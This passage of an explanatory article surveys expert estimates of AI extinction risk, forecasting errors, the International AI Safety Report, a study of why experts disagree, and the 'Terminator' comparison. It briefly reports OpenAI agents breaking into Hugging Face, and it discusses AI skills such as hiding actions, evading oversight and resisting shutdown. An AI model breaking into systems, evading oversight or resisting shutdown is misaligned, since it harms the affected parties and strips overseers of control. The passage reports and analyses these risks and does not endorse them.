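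Figures also change as people repeat them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median AI researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The survey question also included futures in which everyone lives but permanently loses power. In September 2026, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10% within the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which would mean about four years instead of ten.

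Forecasters have made the same kind of mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has a standing panel of experts called LEAP. One of its reports presented 23% as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but the experts had been predicting what share of their own panel would *say* in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The institute corrected this after a critic noticed, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The panel's newer questions, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, are more precise. Experts give separate forecasts for a disaster from any source that kills over 10% of people and for one on that scale that AI directly causes.

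### The International AI Safety Report on loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that AI systems at the time couldn't cause humanity to lose control but were getting better at some relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. Axios lists other skills they would need, including hiding what they do, evading oversight and resisting shutdown.

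In July, OpenAI's agents showed some of these skills when they broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face shut them out within days, so the attack falls short of the report's definition of loss of control and doesn't refute its conclusion. But the agents were more capable than any system that could be tested for the report in February, so its assessment of "current" systems is already out of date.

The report describes wide disagreement among experts about the chance of a future loss of control, and does not try to settle it. Its definition of loss of control covers both a single machine and a swarm, so it does not distinguish between them.

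### The premises that divide experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an experiment in which 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spent weeks discussing it. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The discussions brought the two groups only slightly closer together.

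Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the source of such disagreements without needing to put anyone in a room. They used AI models to analyse the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, on which many well-known AI researchers and executives have appeared. An early version of the study came out in December 2025. It works like this:

1. The models summarise what each guest said about AI risk and extract the conclusions, 1,943 in all.
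2. They break the argument for each conclusion into premises, including ones the speaker left unstated. They label each premise as a fact, a forecast, a claim about cause and effect, a definition or a value judgement.
3. On existential risk, they compare every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. That gives 9,182 pairs, of which 7,526 really contradict each other.
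4. For each of these pairs, they look for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

About 40% of the roots of disagreement concerned cause and effect, 26% were forecasts, 19% concerned current facts, and 11% concerned values. The two sides therefore mostly agree about what today's AI can do and that extinction would be terrible.

The study compares LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, with Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Three root disagreements separate them:

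- **Speed.** LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Yampolskiy expects systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves.
- **Recovery.** LeCun thinks well-behaved AIs could contain a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks an existential disaster leaves no second chance.
- **Precedent.** LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy doubts that this record applies to a disaster nobody survives.

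Another major dispute among the guests was over where an AI's goals come from. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that left no place for people. Some optimists argued, like LeCun, that AI lacks evolved drives because it is designed.

LeCun also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry quickly, so that nobody keeps a decisive lead. That would make a takeover by a single system less likely. Someone who agrees with him about this but with Yampolskiy on everything else should worry about many dangerous AIs instead of one.

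The counts look more precise than they are. One optimistic argument can appear in about a hundred pairs, so thousands of pairs don't amount to thousands of separate disagreements. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196, but this tested whether the models had understood the speakers, which is easier than identifying the cause of a dispute. Podcast guests are also an unusual sample of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's much smaller experiment, which used real conversations, gives the result some support, since it also found that people disagreed more about forecasts and causes than about values.

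Some experts may also rate the risk low because they don't know the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the main argument for expecting an AI to resist shutdown. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry seek them out.

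### Is "Terminator" a fair comparison?

Many researchers dislike the comparison to *The Terminator*, including some who think AI could kill everyone. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, has joked that news stories illustrated with armed robots sum up the scenario AI researchers *don't* worry about. In his view, these stories wrongly suggest that the danger comes from machines becoming conscious or evil, and that it requires robots, when a misaligned superintelligence would need only an internet connection.

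The films could also lead people to look for the wrong warning signs. Someone who expects metal skeletons with red eyes may not be alarmed when a company lets an AI run its security. Van Erven worries that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent harms, and a film about killer robots does little to correct that. The films may also understate the danger, because in them the human resistance has beaten Skynet by 2029 with guns and explosives.

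A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, took the opposite view in 2022, arguing that AI risk really is like *Terminator* and that people should stop denying it. There is a good case for this, because in the theory that worries many researchers, a machine comes into conflict with people, resists being switched off, as Skynet does in *Terminator 2*, and wins. A campaigner who says the danger is nothing like the film and then describes an AI that wipes out humanity will sound confused or dishonest. Even Christiano accepted the comparison for the second half of his scenario.

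A researcher who co-wrote the 2020 survey replied to the essay with the survey's results. He counted two of the five scenarios as arguably Terminator-like, the single hostile AI and the influence-seeking AIs, and noted that their medians were only 10% and 12%. He suggested saying that AI risk *could* be like *Terminator*. The essay's writer conceded that it had described the views of a narrow part of the field.

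On average, respondents gave those two scenarios 16% each, or about a third of the total together. That share is large enough that the comparison with The Terminator isn't absurd. But half of it comes from a scenario with several AIs, so it supports the film's war between people and machines better than its single Skynet.
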